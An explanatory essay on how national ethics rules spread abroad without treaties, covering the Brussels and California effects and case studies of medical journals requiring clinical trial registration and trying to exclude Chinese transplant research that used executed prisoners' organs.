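# Why some national ethics rules spread abroad without treaties while others stall

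## How a country's rule can take effect abroad without a treaty

A national law ordinarily governs conduct inside the country that passed it, and countries that want a common rule negotiate a treaty, but some laws take effect abroad without one. After the European Union adopted REACH, its 2006 chemical safety regulation, the American manufacturer Dow Chemical announced that all its production would comply, including what it sold outside Europe. The EU's labour rules also bind foreign companies that employ people in Europe, but those companies can still offer shorter holidays and longer hours at home.

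*Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) discusses one rule that came to govern conduct in other countries and a similar one that did not. The difference matters for rules about ethics, such as how researchers may treat patients, what companies may do with personal data, or which experiments on dangerous pathogens are acceptable, because countries disagree about these matters and seldom bind themselves to a common answer. When such a rule does spread, it usually has a channel, which is a route by which it reaches people abroad. Often it also has a gatekeeper, a body that controls something those people need and can require them to follow the rule to get it. The EU controls access to European customers. Medical journals control publication, and they used that control to make researchers register clinical trials.

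### Law, practice and reach

A rule spreads in law ("de jure") when another country enacts a similar one, and in practice ("de facto") when people or firms abroad follow it although their own law does not require it. People also use "spread" for extraterritorial application, in which a law by its own terms binds people outside the country, for instance because they serve customers inside it.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed how organisations handle personal data in the EU since 2018, illustrates three ways a rule can take effect abroad without a treaty. If an online shop in California sells to people in France, the GDPR binds it directly, which is extraterritorial application. In 2018 Brazil adopted a data protection law inspired by the GDPR, so the rule spread in law. If the Californian shop also gives customers in Texas the rights it must give customers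 in France, the rule has spread in practice. The GDPR does not require this, because it does not cover dealings between an American business and American consumers, as *Cost-Based California Effects* (Frankenreiter, 2022) points out. Google and Facebook appeared to extend rights in this way in the spring of 2018, when they announced new privacy policies for users everywhere.

The privacy scholar Graham Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, complains that writers use "Brussels effect" loosely for any or all of these. He distinguishes four effects, three of which match the categories above: extraterritorial application, imitation by foreign legislatures, and voluntary adoption by companies. The fourth is the entry of EU rules into international agreements and technical standards, which other countries then write into their own law. Greenleaf's list is useful because each effect needs different evidence.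 Researchers can use statutes to establish that a legislature imitated a rule, but they need other evidence to tell whether a company in a country with no such statute has changed what it does.

A new statute, or even a ratified treaty, also doesn't prove that anything has changed in practice. Many countries ratified International Labour Organization treaties that guarantee welfare rights, but ratification led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries, because the poorer signatories lacked the money.

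### Why a government copies another government

That labour example comes from *Introduction* (2006), a survey that opens a set of papers on the spread of free markets and democracy. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett define diffusion there as occurring when one government's decisions depend systematically on choices other governments have already made. They sort the explanations for it into coercion, competition, learning and emulation.

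Under coercion, a powerful country, or an organisation it influences, changes a weaker country's incentives so that adopting a policy becomes the better option. Loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) with policy conditions attached are the standard example. To show coercion, a researcher must identify who applied the pressure, and show that they favoured the policy and that the adopters depended on them more than other countries did. This is difficult because some governments take IMF loans partly to get the conditions, since an outside demand gives them cover for a policy they already prefer.

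Competition spreads policies between equals, as governments adopt what their rivals for investment or export customers have adopted. Developing countries were much more likely to sign investment treaties, which give foreign investors better legal protection, once their main competitors had signed. Competition can also push standards down. After the United States reformed its corporate taxes in 1986, the countries that followed most closely had similar economies and competed with it for investment.

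A government learns from other countries when their experience changes its beliefs about what works. If learning drives the spread of a policy, measurable success in one country should make adoption elsewhere more likely. Governments can draw unsound lessons, however. When rich countries cut public employment in the 1980s and 1990s, they responded to evidence that cuts helped growth and largely discounted evidence that larger public sectors helped it.

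In emulation, governments adopt a policy because experts or peer countries regard it as what a proper state does, and they need no evidence that it has worked. Between 1950 and 1970 all countries expanded mass schooling, whatever their ideology or level of development. Governments that Amnesty International criticises for abuses still sign human rights treaties.

The four explanations overlap. A country may follow IMF advice because it needs the loan or because its finance ministry has come to share the IMF's economics, and outsiders can find it hard to tell which. Simmons and colleagues treat emulation partly as what is left to test after allowing for the other three explanations. That is a sensible precaution for ethics rules, because it is easy to assume that they spread on the merits of their principles.

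A foreign rule can also become domestic law when firms that already comply with it lobby their own government to impose it on everyone. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) lists this among the routes by which rules spread in law, along with copying a blueprint, international negotiation and pressure through trade. In this case firms change their practice before the law changes, an idea that goes back to a study of American car exhaust.

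### The California effect

In the 1970s Los Angeles had severe air pollution, and California sought an exemption from the federal Clean Air Act so that it could set stricter limits on car emissions. David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, later coined the term "California effect" for the way the state's strict standards tended to spread to other places. In an interview for the radio report *The impact of California's environmental regulations ripples across the U.S* (Ma and Woods, 2022), Vogel still called car emissions the prime example.

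Many later writers attribute the effect to production costs, as when a carmaker builds one clean car for California and sells it everywhere. Frankenreiter notes that Vogel's book *Trading Up* (1995) instead described firms that had met California's strict standard and then pressed for the same standard elsewhere, where it would burden competitors that had not yet paid to meet it. Vogel did not suggest that California's rules changed cars sold in states without similar rules.

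In the 1980s, German carmakers exported heavily to the United States and already built cars that could pass tougher tests, which strengthened the German government's push for tighter emission limits across the European Community. Public alarm about acid rain was the other reason for that push. Among developing countries, India banned the import and production of certain chemicals after Germany, the leading buyer of its leather goods, restricted them. Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, recount both episodes but caution that a handful of cases cannot show whether such tightening is typical.

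There is evidence against a general effect even within the United States. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, examined the cost of controlling pollution in each state from 1977 to 1994 and found "at best a minor role for California". However, their measure covered all kinds of pollution control, much of which concerns factories rather than goods that cross state lines, and a factory in Nevada does not have to meet California's emissions rules to sell its products there.

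### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford applied the California effect to the world market and tried to specify when it occurs. She uses the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules through the pull of the EU market, and argues that it occurs only when five conditions are all met.

The market must be large relative to a firm's other markets. An EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars changed what Japanese and Korean manufacturers did, because they sold many cars in Europe, but it had little effect on American manufacturers, which sold almost none there. The regulator must also be able to write workable rules and punish violations, above all by shutting offenders out of the market. This is why Bradford did not expect fast-growing Asian economies to set world standards as soon as their markets became big enough.

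The government must also want strict rules. A firm that meets the strictest standard usually meets the laxer ones too, so only the strictest standard can displace the rest. Until the 1980s, the United States often had the strictest consumer and environmental protection rules, and European firms adjusted to them.

The rule must also apply to something that cannot move away, which economists call an inelastic target. Consumers are one example, since European shoppers will not emigrate to buy a banned toy. Capital moves more easily, so if the EU taxed financial transactions, traders could take their business to another financial centre.

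These four conditions secure compliance inside the strict market. For the rule to take effect abroad, production must also be "non-divisible", or hard to split by market. The reason can be legal. In 2001 the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell after the American authorities had cleared it. Two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another, so the EU's decision ended the deal everywhere. The reason can also be practical, as when farmers find it costly to keep genetically modified crops apart from other crops all the way from the field to the ship. Labour is easy to split. A company can run one holiday policy in Lyon and another in Ohio, which explains why the working-time rules stayed in Europe. Film distributors can also split the DVD market by giving each region its own code.

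In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) says that reputation also discourages some firms from splitting production between markets. They could do so cheaply but do not want to be seen giving other customers less protection than Europeans get.

Critics dispute whether adopting a foreign rule in this way is voluntary. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), by the Washington think tank ITIF, describes market-access conditions and extraterritorial laws as coercion that imposes rules on people who had no vote on them. Bradford concedes that foreign firms would often prefer another rule and speaks of "involuntary incentives", but she denies that the EU coerces anyone, because its influence arose largely as a by-product of building its own internal market. The dispute is partly about intent. Theorists of coercion usually assume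 a powerful state that sets out to change another's policy, and a by-product does not fit that definition. Whether the influence was intended may not matter much to a small exporter with one big customer. The democratic objection applies either way, because the people affected had no say in the rule.

### The firm's choice, in numbers

The fifth condition depends on a calculation that Siegmann and Anderljung break into two steps. The firm first decides whether the market with the strict rule is worth staying in. If it stays, it chooses between selling the compliant product everywhere and selling a strict version where the rule applies and a laxer one elsewhere, which they call differentiation.

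Suppose a software company earns €40 million a year in a strict market, and one-off work costing €8 million would make its product comply there. The company does the work and stays, then decides whether to sell the compliant version elsewhere too. Because it pays the €8 million either way, that decision depends on the yearly cost of each option outside the strict market.

A company that sells the strict version everywhere takes on extra compliance work for customers whose law does not require it. Suppose there are 20 million of these customers and the work costs €0.50 for each, or €10 million in total. If the company also gains €3 million from buyers who trust the stricter product, the net cost is €7 million. Selling two versions would cost €9 million: €6 million to maintain duplicate systems, €1 million to work out which law covers each customer, and €2 million to keep separate compliance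 records for the second version.

The company applies the strict rule everywhere when $D + I + R > C - B$, where $D$ is the cost of duplication, $I$ of identifying customers, $R$ of keeping a second set of records and $C$ of the extra compliance, and $B$ is the benefit from trust. Here the left side is 9 and the right side is 7, so the rule spreads in practice.

If the engineers find they can meet the rule by switching off a feature for customers in the strict market, the cost of duplication falls from €6 million to €2 million, and the other figures stay the same.

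| Yearly amount outside the strict market | Costly to split | Cheap to split |
|---|---|---|
| Extra compliance | €10m | €10m |
| Benefit from buyers' trust | −€3m | −€3m |
| **One strict version everywhere** | **€7m** | **€7m** |
| Duplicate systems | €6m | €2m |
| Identifying customers | €1m | €1m |
| Second set of records | €2m | €2m |
| **Two versions** | **€9m** | **€5m** |

The company now keeps the laxer version for everyone else, although the law, the regulator and the size of the market are the same in both columns. Its choice changes at a duplication cost of €4 million, where the two options cost the same.

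To comply with a 2018 revision of European driver-assistance rules, Tesla used a software update to reduce Autopilot's functions in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. Siegmann and Anderljung call such changes late "forks" in a product. If a rule requires changes at an early stage, such as to the data used to train a system, a firm that wants two versions must fork the product early, which is expensive. Technical progress can undo a Brussels effect by making separate versions easier to produce. Bradford acknowledges that firms unable to separate their data operations today may learn to do so.

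A firm's reason for choosing the strict version also matters for judging the result. If the firm chose it because customers abroad will pay for better protection, everyone concerned gains. If it only wanted to avoid duplication costs, Frankenreiter argues, the firm and its customers abroad might both have preferred the local standard.

### Telling spread from coincidence

Two countries can adopt similar rules because one influenced the other, or because both faced the same problem at the same time. Simmons and colleagues treat independent choice as the null hypothesis, the explanation assumed unless evidence contradicts it. It is often a strong alternative to influence, because falling transport costs, a new technology or a scandal can affect many governments at once. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, offers another explanation, in which regulators facing an uncertain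 problem watch each other and borrow selectively. Rules then converge without any single country setting the standard, and the EU adopts ideas from others as well as supplying them.

Timing is the simplest check. Change abroad should follow the rule, preferably soon after a known date, and records should go back far enough to show what was happening before. Frankenreiter collected the privacy policies of 693 websites every week from late November 2017 to October 2019, starting about half a year before the GDPR took effect. A burst of changes around that date is hard to explain as a gradual shift in opinion. But timing cannot rule out that another event in the same month caused the changes, or show whom they protected.

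If market pull explains a change, places more exposed to the strict market should change more than places less exposed. Earlier studies of environmental rules often tested this badly, with mixed results, by checking whether countries that traded more had stricter standards. A country can trade a great deal with partners whose rules are as lax as its own. Perkins and Neumayer looked only at the car industry and built a measure that rises as a developing country exports more cars and parts to places with strict emission limits. Countries that scored higher tended to have stricter limits at home, as did countries with more foreign investment in their car industries. These are associations, and a third factor could still drive both exports and standards, but it would have to work through the destination of car exports in particular.

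To study a rule on internet services, researchers can compare how the same firm treats customers in different countries. *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, a 2026 study, compared visits to the same 525 popular websites from ten countries. Visitors from EU countries encountered about half as many tracker connections as visitors from elsewhere, which is direct evidence that sites treat visitors differently by location. However, 28% of the sites showed a cookie banner in all ten countries, which the study describes as a "moderate Brussels effect". Showing banners everywhere costs firms little, while tracking earns them money, so this split is roughly what one would expect from comparing the costs.

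Enthusiasts most often fail to check whether companies apply different policies in different countries. Global policies are easy to find because companies announce them, while firms that keep two versions do so quietly. Most American services in Frankenreiter's sample treated European and American users differently. A ProMarket article on the study describes the worldwide policies of Google and Facebook, which had been taken as typical of the industry, as outliers.

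## Registering clinical trials: a rule carried by medical journals

A website can show different privacy notices in France and Texas. Clinical trials, which test treatments on people, leave less room for such differences, because anyone in any country can read a trial's entry in a public register. In 2004, only a small proportion of trials were registered.

Suppose a company runs ten trials of a new antidepressant. In four the drug beats a placebo, and journals publish the results. In the other six it does no better than the placebo, and the company leaves the results unpublished. A doctor who reads every published trial sees four successes and no failures. If the company had registered all ten trials before the first patient enrolled, the doctor could see that six were missing and ask about them.

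A registry entry also names the trial's primary outcome, the main result its designers planned to measure. If a team planned to count deaths after a year but then reports only an improvement at three months, an editor can notice the switch by comparing the paper with the entry.

Trial results can go unpublished without anyone lying. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a small group of editors of general medical journals, explained why in a 2004 statement, *Clinical Trial Registration*. Researchers and editors are most interested in trials that show a large effect, less interested in those where a new treatment does worse than the old one, and least interested in inconclusive ones. Results that threaten somebody's profits are especially likely to stay hidden. According to Viergever and Li (2015), in *Trends in global clinical trial registration*, more than half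 of trials are never published.

### The American law before 2005

The United States had required registration of some trials since 1997. Section 113 of that year's Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act covered trials testing whether a drug works against a "serious or life-threatening" condition, if the sponsor was testing the drug under an application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, opened ClinicalTrials.gov in February 2000 to hold the entries. Congress meant the registry mainly to help patients find trials they could join.

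Companies registered a smaller share of their required trials than the NIH did. When the FDA checked a sample of cancer trials, it found 91% of the required NIH trials in the registry but only 48% of the required industry trials. Another FDA check, covering May to July 2004, found 95% and 66%, according to the National Cancer Institute's article *Number of Clinical Trial Registrations Increases*. *ClinicalTrials.gov; A Report to the Board of Scientific Counselors* (Zarin, Bergeris and colleagues, 2005), written at the National Library of Medicine, which runs the registry, described the law's weaknesses. The act did not define "serious or life-threatening", so nobody could list the trials that companies were required to register. It also left out devices and surgery and provided no specific means of enforcement.

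In May 2005, European companies generally did not have to publish a trial's results or even reveal that it had taken place, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Editors reiterate trial registration call* (2005).

### The editors' condition

In September 2004 all eleven ICMJE member journals published a statement that they would consider a trial for publication only if its investigators had entered it in a public registry. The members included *The New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and *The Lancet*, along with national journals from countries such as Norway, Croatia and New Zealand. Investigators had to register trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005 by the time the first patient joined, and trials already under way by 13 September 2005.

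The policy covered any study that assigns people to different treatments to compare the effects on their health, so it applied to surgery and behavioural therapy as well as drugs. It exempted early trials that look mainly for toxicity. An acceptable registry had to be free to the public, searchable, open to all registrants, and run by a non-profit body that checked the data. The editors knew of only one that qualified, ClinicalTrials.gov.

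At that point the American registry accepted only trials that came under an FDA application or had US government funding. In October 2004 the library opened it to trials from anywhere to accommodate the editors' policy, according to NLM Technical Bulletin's *ClinicalTrials.gov Scope Expanded* (2005). Each trial had to follow the rules of its own health authority and have approval from an ethics committee, an independent group that must clear research on people before it starts. Researchers outside the United States could then meet the journals' requirement by registering in a database that Congress had created for American patients.

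De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues (2005) complained in *Update on Trials Registration* that some companies were entering "investigational drug" in the registry where the law required the drug's name. In this second statement, from May 2005, the editors adopted a list of 20 required items from a World Health Organization (WHO) advisory group, including the funder, the planned number of patients and the primary outcome. They would treat blank or meaningless fields as a failure to register. They kept some discretion over exploratory trials, but authors who had not registered one would have to persuade the editor they had a good reason.

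Eleven journals published only a small part of the world's trials, but their rule could influence many more. Investigators had to decide whether to register by the time the first patient enrolled, before they knew which journal would accept the results. Registering was free, and failing to register closed off the leading journals for good. Researchers who ended up publishing in a minor specialist journal therefore had the same reason to register as those who published in *JAMA*. Because the editors acted together, an author could not take an unregistered trial from one of the eleven to another.

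Sponsors objected that registration would add bureaucracy and reveal their plans to competitors. The editors replied that greater public confidence would make up for these drawbacks. They controlled publication in their journals, which academics need for their careers and companies need to persuade doctors. Editors also tried to use this control to influence transplant research, with less success.

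### The summer of 2005

Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, compared the registry's contents on 20 May and 11 October, almost four months before and four weeks after the 13 September deadline. Entries rose by 73%, from 13,153 to 22,714, mostly in the weeks around the deadline. The table shows who registered the interventional trials, in which researchers assign the treatment. It excludes observational studies.

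| Registered by | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | 8,688 | 9,796 |
| Companies | 2,064 | 4,734 |
| Universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 |
| **All interventional trials** | **11,025** | **19,355** |

If the journals caused the rise, it should be largest among the people who most need to publish. Federal agencies, which already registered most of what the law required of them, increased their number of registered trials by 13%. Universities and similar bodies had almost 18 times as many trials in the registry in October as in May.

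Many of the new trials also fell outside the American law. Of the trials that companies added between the two dates, 45% did not come under an FDA application, compared with 4% of the company trials already registered in May. The number of organisations and individuals supplying entries rose from 667 to 1,969. Universities, foundations and similar suppliers added 5,307 trials in under five months, 52% of them abroad, compared with 21% of the 249 that such bodies had registered earlier. By October, 59% of these suppliers were outside the United States. The rule had spread in practice, since no treaty or American statute obliged these investigators to register.

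An American trial of calcium supplements had its first ethics approval in August 2003. Its investigators registered it on 7 September 2005, six days before the deadline. They wrote in *Calcium Supplementation Increases Blood Creatinine Concentration in a Randomized Controlled Trial* that this was when they "first became aware of the opportunity".

The entries also became more informative. The share of industry drug trials with a vague intervention name fell from 10% to 2%. Merck left out the drug's name or serial number in 120 of 132 entries in May, but in only 1 of 184 in October. Of GlaxoSmithKline's 232 entries, 48 were still vague.

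Companies were less forthcoming about primary outcomes, which the registry did not require them to report. They reported them for 76% of the trials they added, but Wyeth did so for all 53 of its trials and Novartis for only 8 of 239. Zarin and colleagues graded 657 completed entries from the ten largest drug companies by US sales. Only 31% gave both a specific measure and a time for taking it, and 17% were as vague as "clinical response". An editor cannot use an entry that vague to check whether a paper has switched its primary outcome.

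The study had no comparison group, and it could not measure what share of trials had been registered because nobody knew how many were under way worldwide. The evidence for the journals' influence is the timing and who registered, both of which are hard to explain otherwise.

### Registries and laws after 2005

By April 2007 ClinicalTrials.gov listed more than 40,000 trials. *Update on Trials Registration* (Laine, Horton and colleagues, 2007) reports that investigators, sponsors and government agencies in other countries had asked the editors to accept their local registries. In 2006 the WHO set up its International Clinical Trials Registry Platform, which gathers entries from national and regional registries into one searchable database. From 2007 the editors, by then representing twelve journals, accepted registration in any of the platform's main registries. They also extended their rule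 to early safety trials that began enrolling from July 2008.

The number of registries supplying the platform grew from 3 to 16, and in most regions investigators increasingly used local ones. Viergever and Li counted 3,294 new registrations of interventional trials worldwide in 2004, 15,752 in 2005 and 23,384 in 2013. The 2005 figure included a backlog of older trials. Registrations also grew much faster than publications, from 12 new registrations for every 100 papers on clinical trials in 2004 to 53 in 2005.

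Governments then wrote registration into law. The US Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 widened the range of trials that sponsors must register and added a duty to report results. By 2015 Argentina, Brazil, Canada, India, Israel, South Africa and the EU's member states also had laws on registration. The United Kingdom made registration a condition of ethics approval for all clinical trials. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code of research ethics, also endorsed registration. Most countries, especially poorer ones, still had no such law.

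### How much the journals did

Legislators may not have been following the editors when they passed the new laws. Public anger had already grown over undisclosed safety problems with the antidepressant paroxetine and the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx. American senators introduced a bill on trial registration and results in February 2005, before either of the editors' deadlines, in response to publicised cases of unreported trials. The same scandals could have produced both the journals' policy and the 2007 act. The WHO specified the required data, the United States provided the registry and the editors applied the pressure. This looks more like the mutual borrowing that Crum describes than the export of one country's rule.

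The journals had less effect outside North America and Europe. In India and Japan, registrations rose only a little in 2005, then rose sharply after local measures such as national registries and pressure from funders, ethics committees and local editors. Japan had 4.7 times as many new registrations in 2012 as in 2007, although its spending on health research had grown by only about a tenth. India had 3.7 times as many, while its spending had grown to about one and a half times the 2007 level.

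The deadline raised registrations only briefly in UMIN-CTR, a Japanese registry. According to the *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*, new entries peaked at 112 in September 2005 and then stayed below 40 a month until May 2008. Steady growth began only in April 2009. Some Japanese investigators used ClinicalTrials.gov instead, so the registry does not include every Japanese trial, but the one-month peak suggests that teams registered a backlog of trials to meet the deadline and had not made registration a habit.

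Viergever and Li also found that registration grew more slowly after 2004 in Canada and Australia, which had no law on it, than in the United States and Europe, where they consider legislation to have been already in place. They caution that they did not design their analysis to test the effect of laws. Even so, the journals were only part of the cause. The journals produced the sudden rise of 2005 among people who hoped to publish in leading journals, while local rules prompted much of the registration among people who did not.

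### Late entries and changed outcomes

In 2007 the editors declared that registration had gone from the exception to the rule, but audits of the trials they published found weaker compliance. Huić, Marušić and Marušić, in *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias*, examined 152 randomised trials that ICMJE journals published between September 2005 and April 2008. In 118 of them, recruitment started before registration. Most of these could rely on the September 2005 deadline for ongoing trials, but only 101 of the 152 had registered before it, so at least 17 seem to have met neither requirement and still been accepted.

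At registration, 39% of the trials had no entry for the primary outcome. Investigators who registered before recruiting, as the policy intended, left gaps more often than the others, in 24 of 31 trials compared with 57 of 118. Investigators later made major changes to 31 of the entries. In 78% of trials, the published paper and the registry gave different figures for the planned number of patients. Some of those differences may be innocent, since many trials recruit fewer people than planned, but the registry is supposed to let an editor ask about them. Huić and colleagues concluded that journals needed procedures for checking the data.

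Other journals did less. Viergever and Li report that only 30% of English-language medical journals required or even encouraged registration, and that those journals often made little effort to check. Researchers could find a registration for at least 61% of trials published in 2010, including 64% of those in ICMJE journals and 52% of those elsewhere. The 12-point gap is small, given that ICMJE journals were supposed to make registration a condition of publication. In a sample of urology trials, 59% were registered overall, and 71% were registered in journals whose instructions to authors mentioned registration. Only 17% of papers on randomised trials with Latin American first authors reported a registration.

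Late registration also persisted. A quarter of the trials that entered registries in 2013 had enrolled their first patient in an earlier calendar year. A team that registers late may already have seen some of its data and can choose its stated outcome to match. *Effects of Nasal Corticosteroids on Boosts of Systemic Allergen-Specific IgE Production* reports a Viennese trial that enrolled patients from November 2005, after both deadlines. Its investigators had entered it in EudraCT, a European database, before it started, but not in ClinicalTrials.gov because, they explain, they did not know that this mattered. An Egyptian surgical trial gained ethics approval in October 2024, and its investigators first submitted it to the registry in December 2025. They acknowledge the late registration in *Comparing different techniques of uterine artery occlusion during laparoscopic myomectomy*, published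 in 2026. Two cases cannot show how common this is, but they do show that a paper can be published despite late registration.

Editors have a good reason to be lenient. If they reject a sound trial for late registration, its results may never be published, which is the harm the policy exists to prevent. The threat of rejection encourages researchers to register before a trial starts, but it is awkward to carry out once the trial is over.

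### The duty to report results

Journals cannot sway a sponsor that would rather not publish by threatening to reject its trials. A company with six disappointing antidepressant trials loses nothing if *The Lancet* refuses them. The registration rule avoided this problem because investigators had to register a trial before they knew its results.

The editors also had an interest in limiting the results that registries published, since journals prefer results that have not appeared elsewhere. In 2007 they agreed that a summary of under 500 words in a trial's own registry would not count as prior publication, but warned that a more detailed posting might. They suggested that anyone interested in results registration consider requiring such a summary 24 months after data collection ended if no peer-reviewed paper had appeared by then, but they did not require it themselves. Zarin, Lindberg and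 colleagues (2007) identified other obstacles to a results database. There was no accepted format for summarising results for the public, and critics worried about releasing data that no independent scientist had reviewed.

Congress instead created the duty to post results. In July 2007 the Senate's bill covered only registration, while the House's also required results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clinical Trials Reporting and Publication* (2007). The final act included both. Sponsors of trials within its scope must generally post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the trial's end. The detailed rules took effect only in 2017, and the duty effectively began with trials whose results were due after January 2018, according to *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a tracker run from Oxford by the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science.

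The FDA enforces the duty slowly. It sent more than forty preliminary notices before issuing its first formal notice of noncompliance on 27 April 2021, according to the law firm AGG in *I Know There Was Something I Forgot to Do*. After such a notice, the law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day, but the campaign group UAEM later counted only five notices and no fines. Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October 2026.

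In the spring, the FDA (2026) published an internal analysis that found no reported results for 29.6% of the trials very probably required to report them. On 30 March 2026 the agency wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, responsible for over 3,000 registered trials, asking them to comply voluntarily. The 29.6% figure and the registration rates above cover different sets of trials, so they do not show which duty sponsors obey better. The speed of compliance is easier to compare. Registrations jumped within weeks of a deadline that carried no legal penalty, while almost three in ten of the trials probably required to report results still had none 19 years after Congress passed the act.

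Academic centres, where registrations grew most dramatically in 2005, now tend to report results less reliably than large companies do. In *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, George Tidmarsh, who headed the FDA's drug centre, points to large companies' regulatory departments. He adds that reporting improved after the 2017 rules, particularly for NIH-funded studies.

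Sponsors have a better record on the follow-up studies that the FDA requires, or that they promise, when it approves a drug. They completed these studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs and published the vast majority of the results, according to RAPS's *Study*, a July 2026 report on research in *JAMA Network Open*. These sponsors already have a product on the market and still deal with the regulator, unlike many of the universities and small companies that owe results for a trial that led to no product.

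## Transplant research in China: a rule that journals struggled to enforce

Since the mid-2000s, journals and professional societies have tried to exclude research on organs from executed prisoners, most of it from China. Journals still published hundreds of papers that did not name the source of the organs. The rule is hard to enforce because editors have to rely on the transplant surgeons to report where an organ came from, whereas they can look up a trial's registration number in seconds.

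The rule has two parts. Transplant laws in most countries require consent from the donor or the family, though some presume it unless the person objected. Professional codes add that a condemned prisoner cannot consent freely. The World Medical Association (WMA, 2024) accepts organs from prisoners who die naturally if checks show that they wanted to donate and nobody pressured them. It rejects organs from executed prisoners because, although some may sincerely volunteer, no safeguard could rule out coercion in every case.

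Few statutes explicitly ban organ donation by executed prisoners. Nashan, Wang and Huang (2026) report in *Legal Framework on Organ Donation and Transplantation in China* that mainland China, the United States, Taiwan and Singapore all have the death penalty and that none of them has such a ban. But American authorities have refused every request to donate from death-row inmates. Enforcement abroad therefore fell to the profession's societies and journals.

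### Prisoners as the main source

A 1984 Chinese policy allowed doctors to use the organs of executed criminals. Officials denied the practice for years, even after a former police-hospital doctor described it to a US congressional subcommittee in 2001. In 2005 they acknowledged that more than 90% of transplanted organs came from executed prisoners, according to *Nobel Peace Prize nomination for Doctors Against Forced Organ Harvesting (DAFOH)*, an article by campaigners. The article compares 130 recorded donations from deceased volunteers between 1977 and 2009 with about 120,000 organs transplanted. Living relatives gave some of those organs.

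Wang and Huang, leaders of China's later reform, acknowledge in an article with Nashan that executed prisoners were the primary source of organs until the end of 2014. Wang directs the national organ allocation system, and Huang chairs the national transplant committee. They add that France in the 1950s and the United States in the 1960s and 1970s had similar practices.

### Refusing members, talks and papers

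In April 2006 the British Transplantation Society (2006) criticised China over mounting evidence that surgeons took organs from executed prisoners without the consent of the prisoners or their families. The Transplantation Society, the field's leading international body, decided to admit only doctors who agreed in writing to follow its policy on clinical practice. In *The Transplantation Society's Policy on Interactions With China* (2007), it refused membership to anyone who obtained or transplanted executed prisoners' organs and barred presentations based on such transplants. The Society wanted to keep pressure on China while supporting changes already under way there.

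Journals came under more pressure in 2011. Danovitch, Shapiro and Lavee (2011), in *The Use of Executed Prisoners as a Source of Organ Transplants*, complained that recent articles on liver transplants from executed prisoners dwelt on the patients' complications and paid little attention to the source of the organs. They considered whether journals should refuse all Chinese clinical data or judge it case by case. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, reported that in October several bioethicists, including Arthur Caplan, called in *The Lancet* for a boycott covering meetings, journals and joint research unless someone could verify that the organs had not come from executed prisoners. One American medical journal began to require a statement that no organs had come from executed prisoners. Its editors conceded that a boycott by their journal and its peers was unlikely to end the use of these organs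 by itself.

The societies later took different positions. The Transplantation Society ended its long embargo by holding its 2016 congress in Hong Kong with a number of Chinese speakers, according to BioEdge's *Transplant doctors clash over Chinese organ donor system*. The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation's (ISHLT) *Statement on Transplant Ethics* now rules out any submission involving organs or tissue from donors in China until the society has independent proof that the use of prisoners has stopped. The ISHLT reviews the policy every year.

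Even if all journals had enforced the transplant rule together, they would have been asking more of researchers than the editors who required trial registration. Before 2010, a Chinese surgeon could comply only by using a different supply of organs, and the country had no voluntary donation programme to provide one. The surgeon could give up on foreign journals or leave the source of the organs out of the paper.

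### The 2019 review

Most authors left it out. Wendy Rogers, a bioethicist at Macquarie University in Sydney, and her colleagues searched three databases for studies of patients who had received a heart, liver or lung in mainland China, published in English-language, peer-reviewed journals between January 2000 and April 2017. In *BMJ Open* in 2019, they reported on 445 studies covering 85,477 transplants.

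| What the paper reported | Papers | Share of 445 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the organs came from executed prisoners | 33 | 7.5% |
| That the donors had consented | 6 | 1% |
| That an ethics committee had approved the research | 324 | 73% |

The gap between the last two rows suggests that authors and editors were applying the ordinary rules of research ethics to organ recipients, when the concern was the donors. An ethics committee reviewing a transplant study normally asks whether the recipients agreed to take part. Because the donors die before the study starts, the committee may never consider them.

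Some papers stated that no prisoners were involved, but 19 of these covered 2,688 transplants from before 2010, when China had no volunteer donor programme. A missing statement does not prove that a particular organ came from a prisoner, and several papers may have drawn on the same patients. The review left out kidney transplants, which would have added more papers. Rogers and her colleagues called on journals to retract all the papers until someone had investigated each one.

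### Slow retractions

By October 2025, journals had retracted 44 of the 445 papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Despite new retractions, suspect organ transplant papers remain in the literature* (2025). At least 17 more still carried expressions of concern from 2019 or 2020, which warn readers about a paper without retracting it.

*PLOS ONE* and *Transplantation* retracted 15 papers within a month in 2019, Retraction Watch reported at the time. When the site counted 30 retractions and 13 expressions of concern across all journals, only two of the retractions predated the review. Retractions then slowed. The review named 173 journals, but Rogers and her colleagues had not written to them. The publisher Elsevier said it first learned of the problem in August 2023, and one of its journals retracted eight liver papers in October 2025. In late 2024 and 2025, a volunteer from the International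 Coalition to End Transplant Abuse in China (ETAC), a campaign group, emailed every journal on the list, and Rogers thinks the emails may explain the recent rise in retractions. The publisher Wolters Kluwer retracted nine more papers in 2026, according to ETAC.

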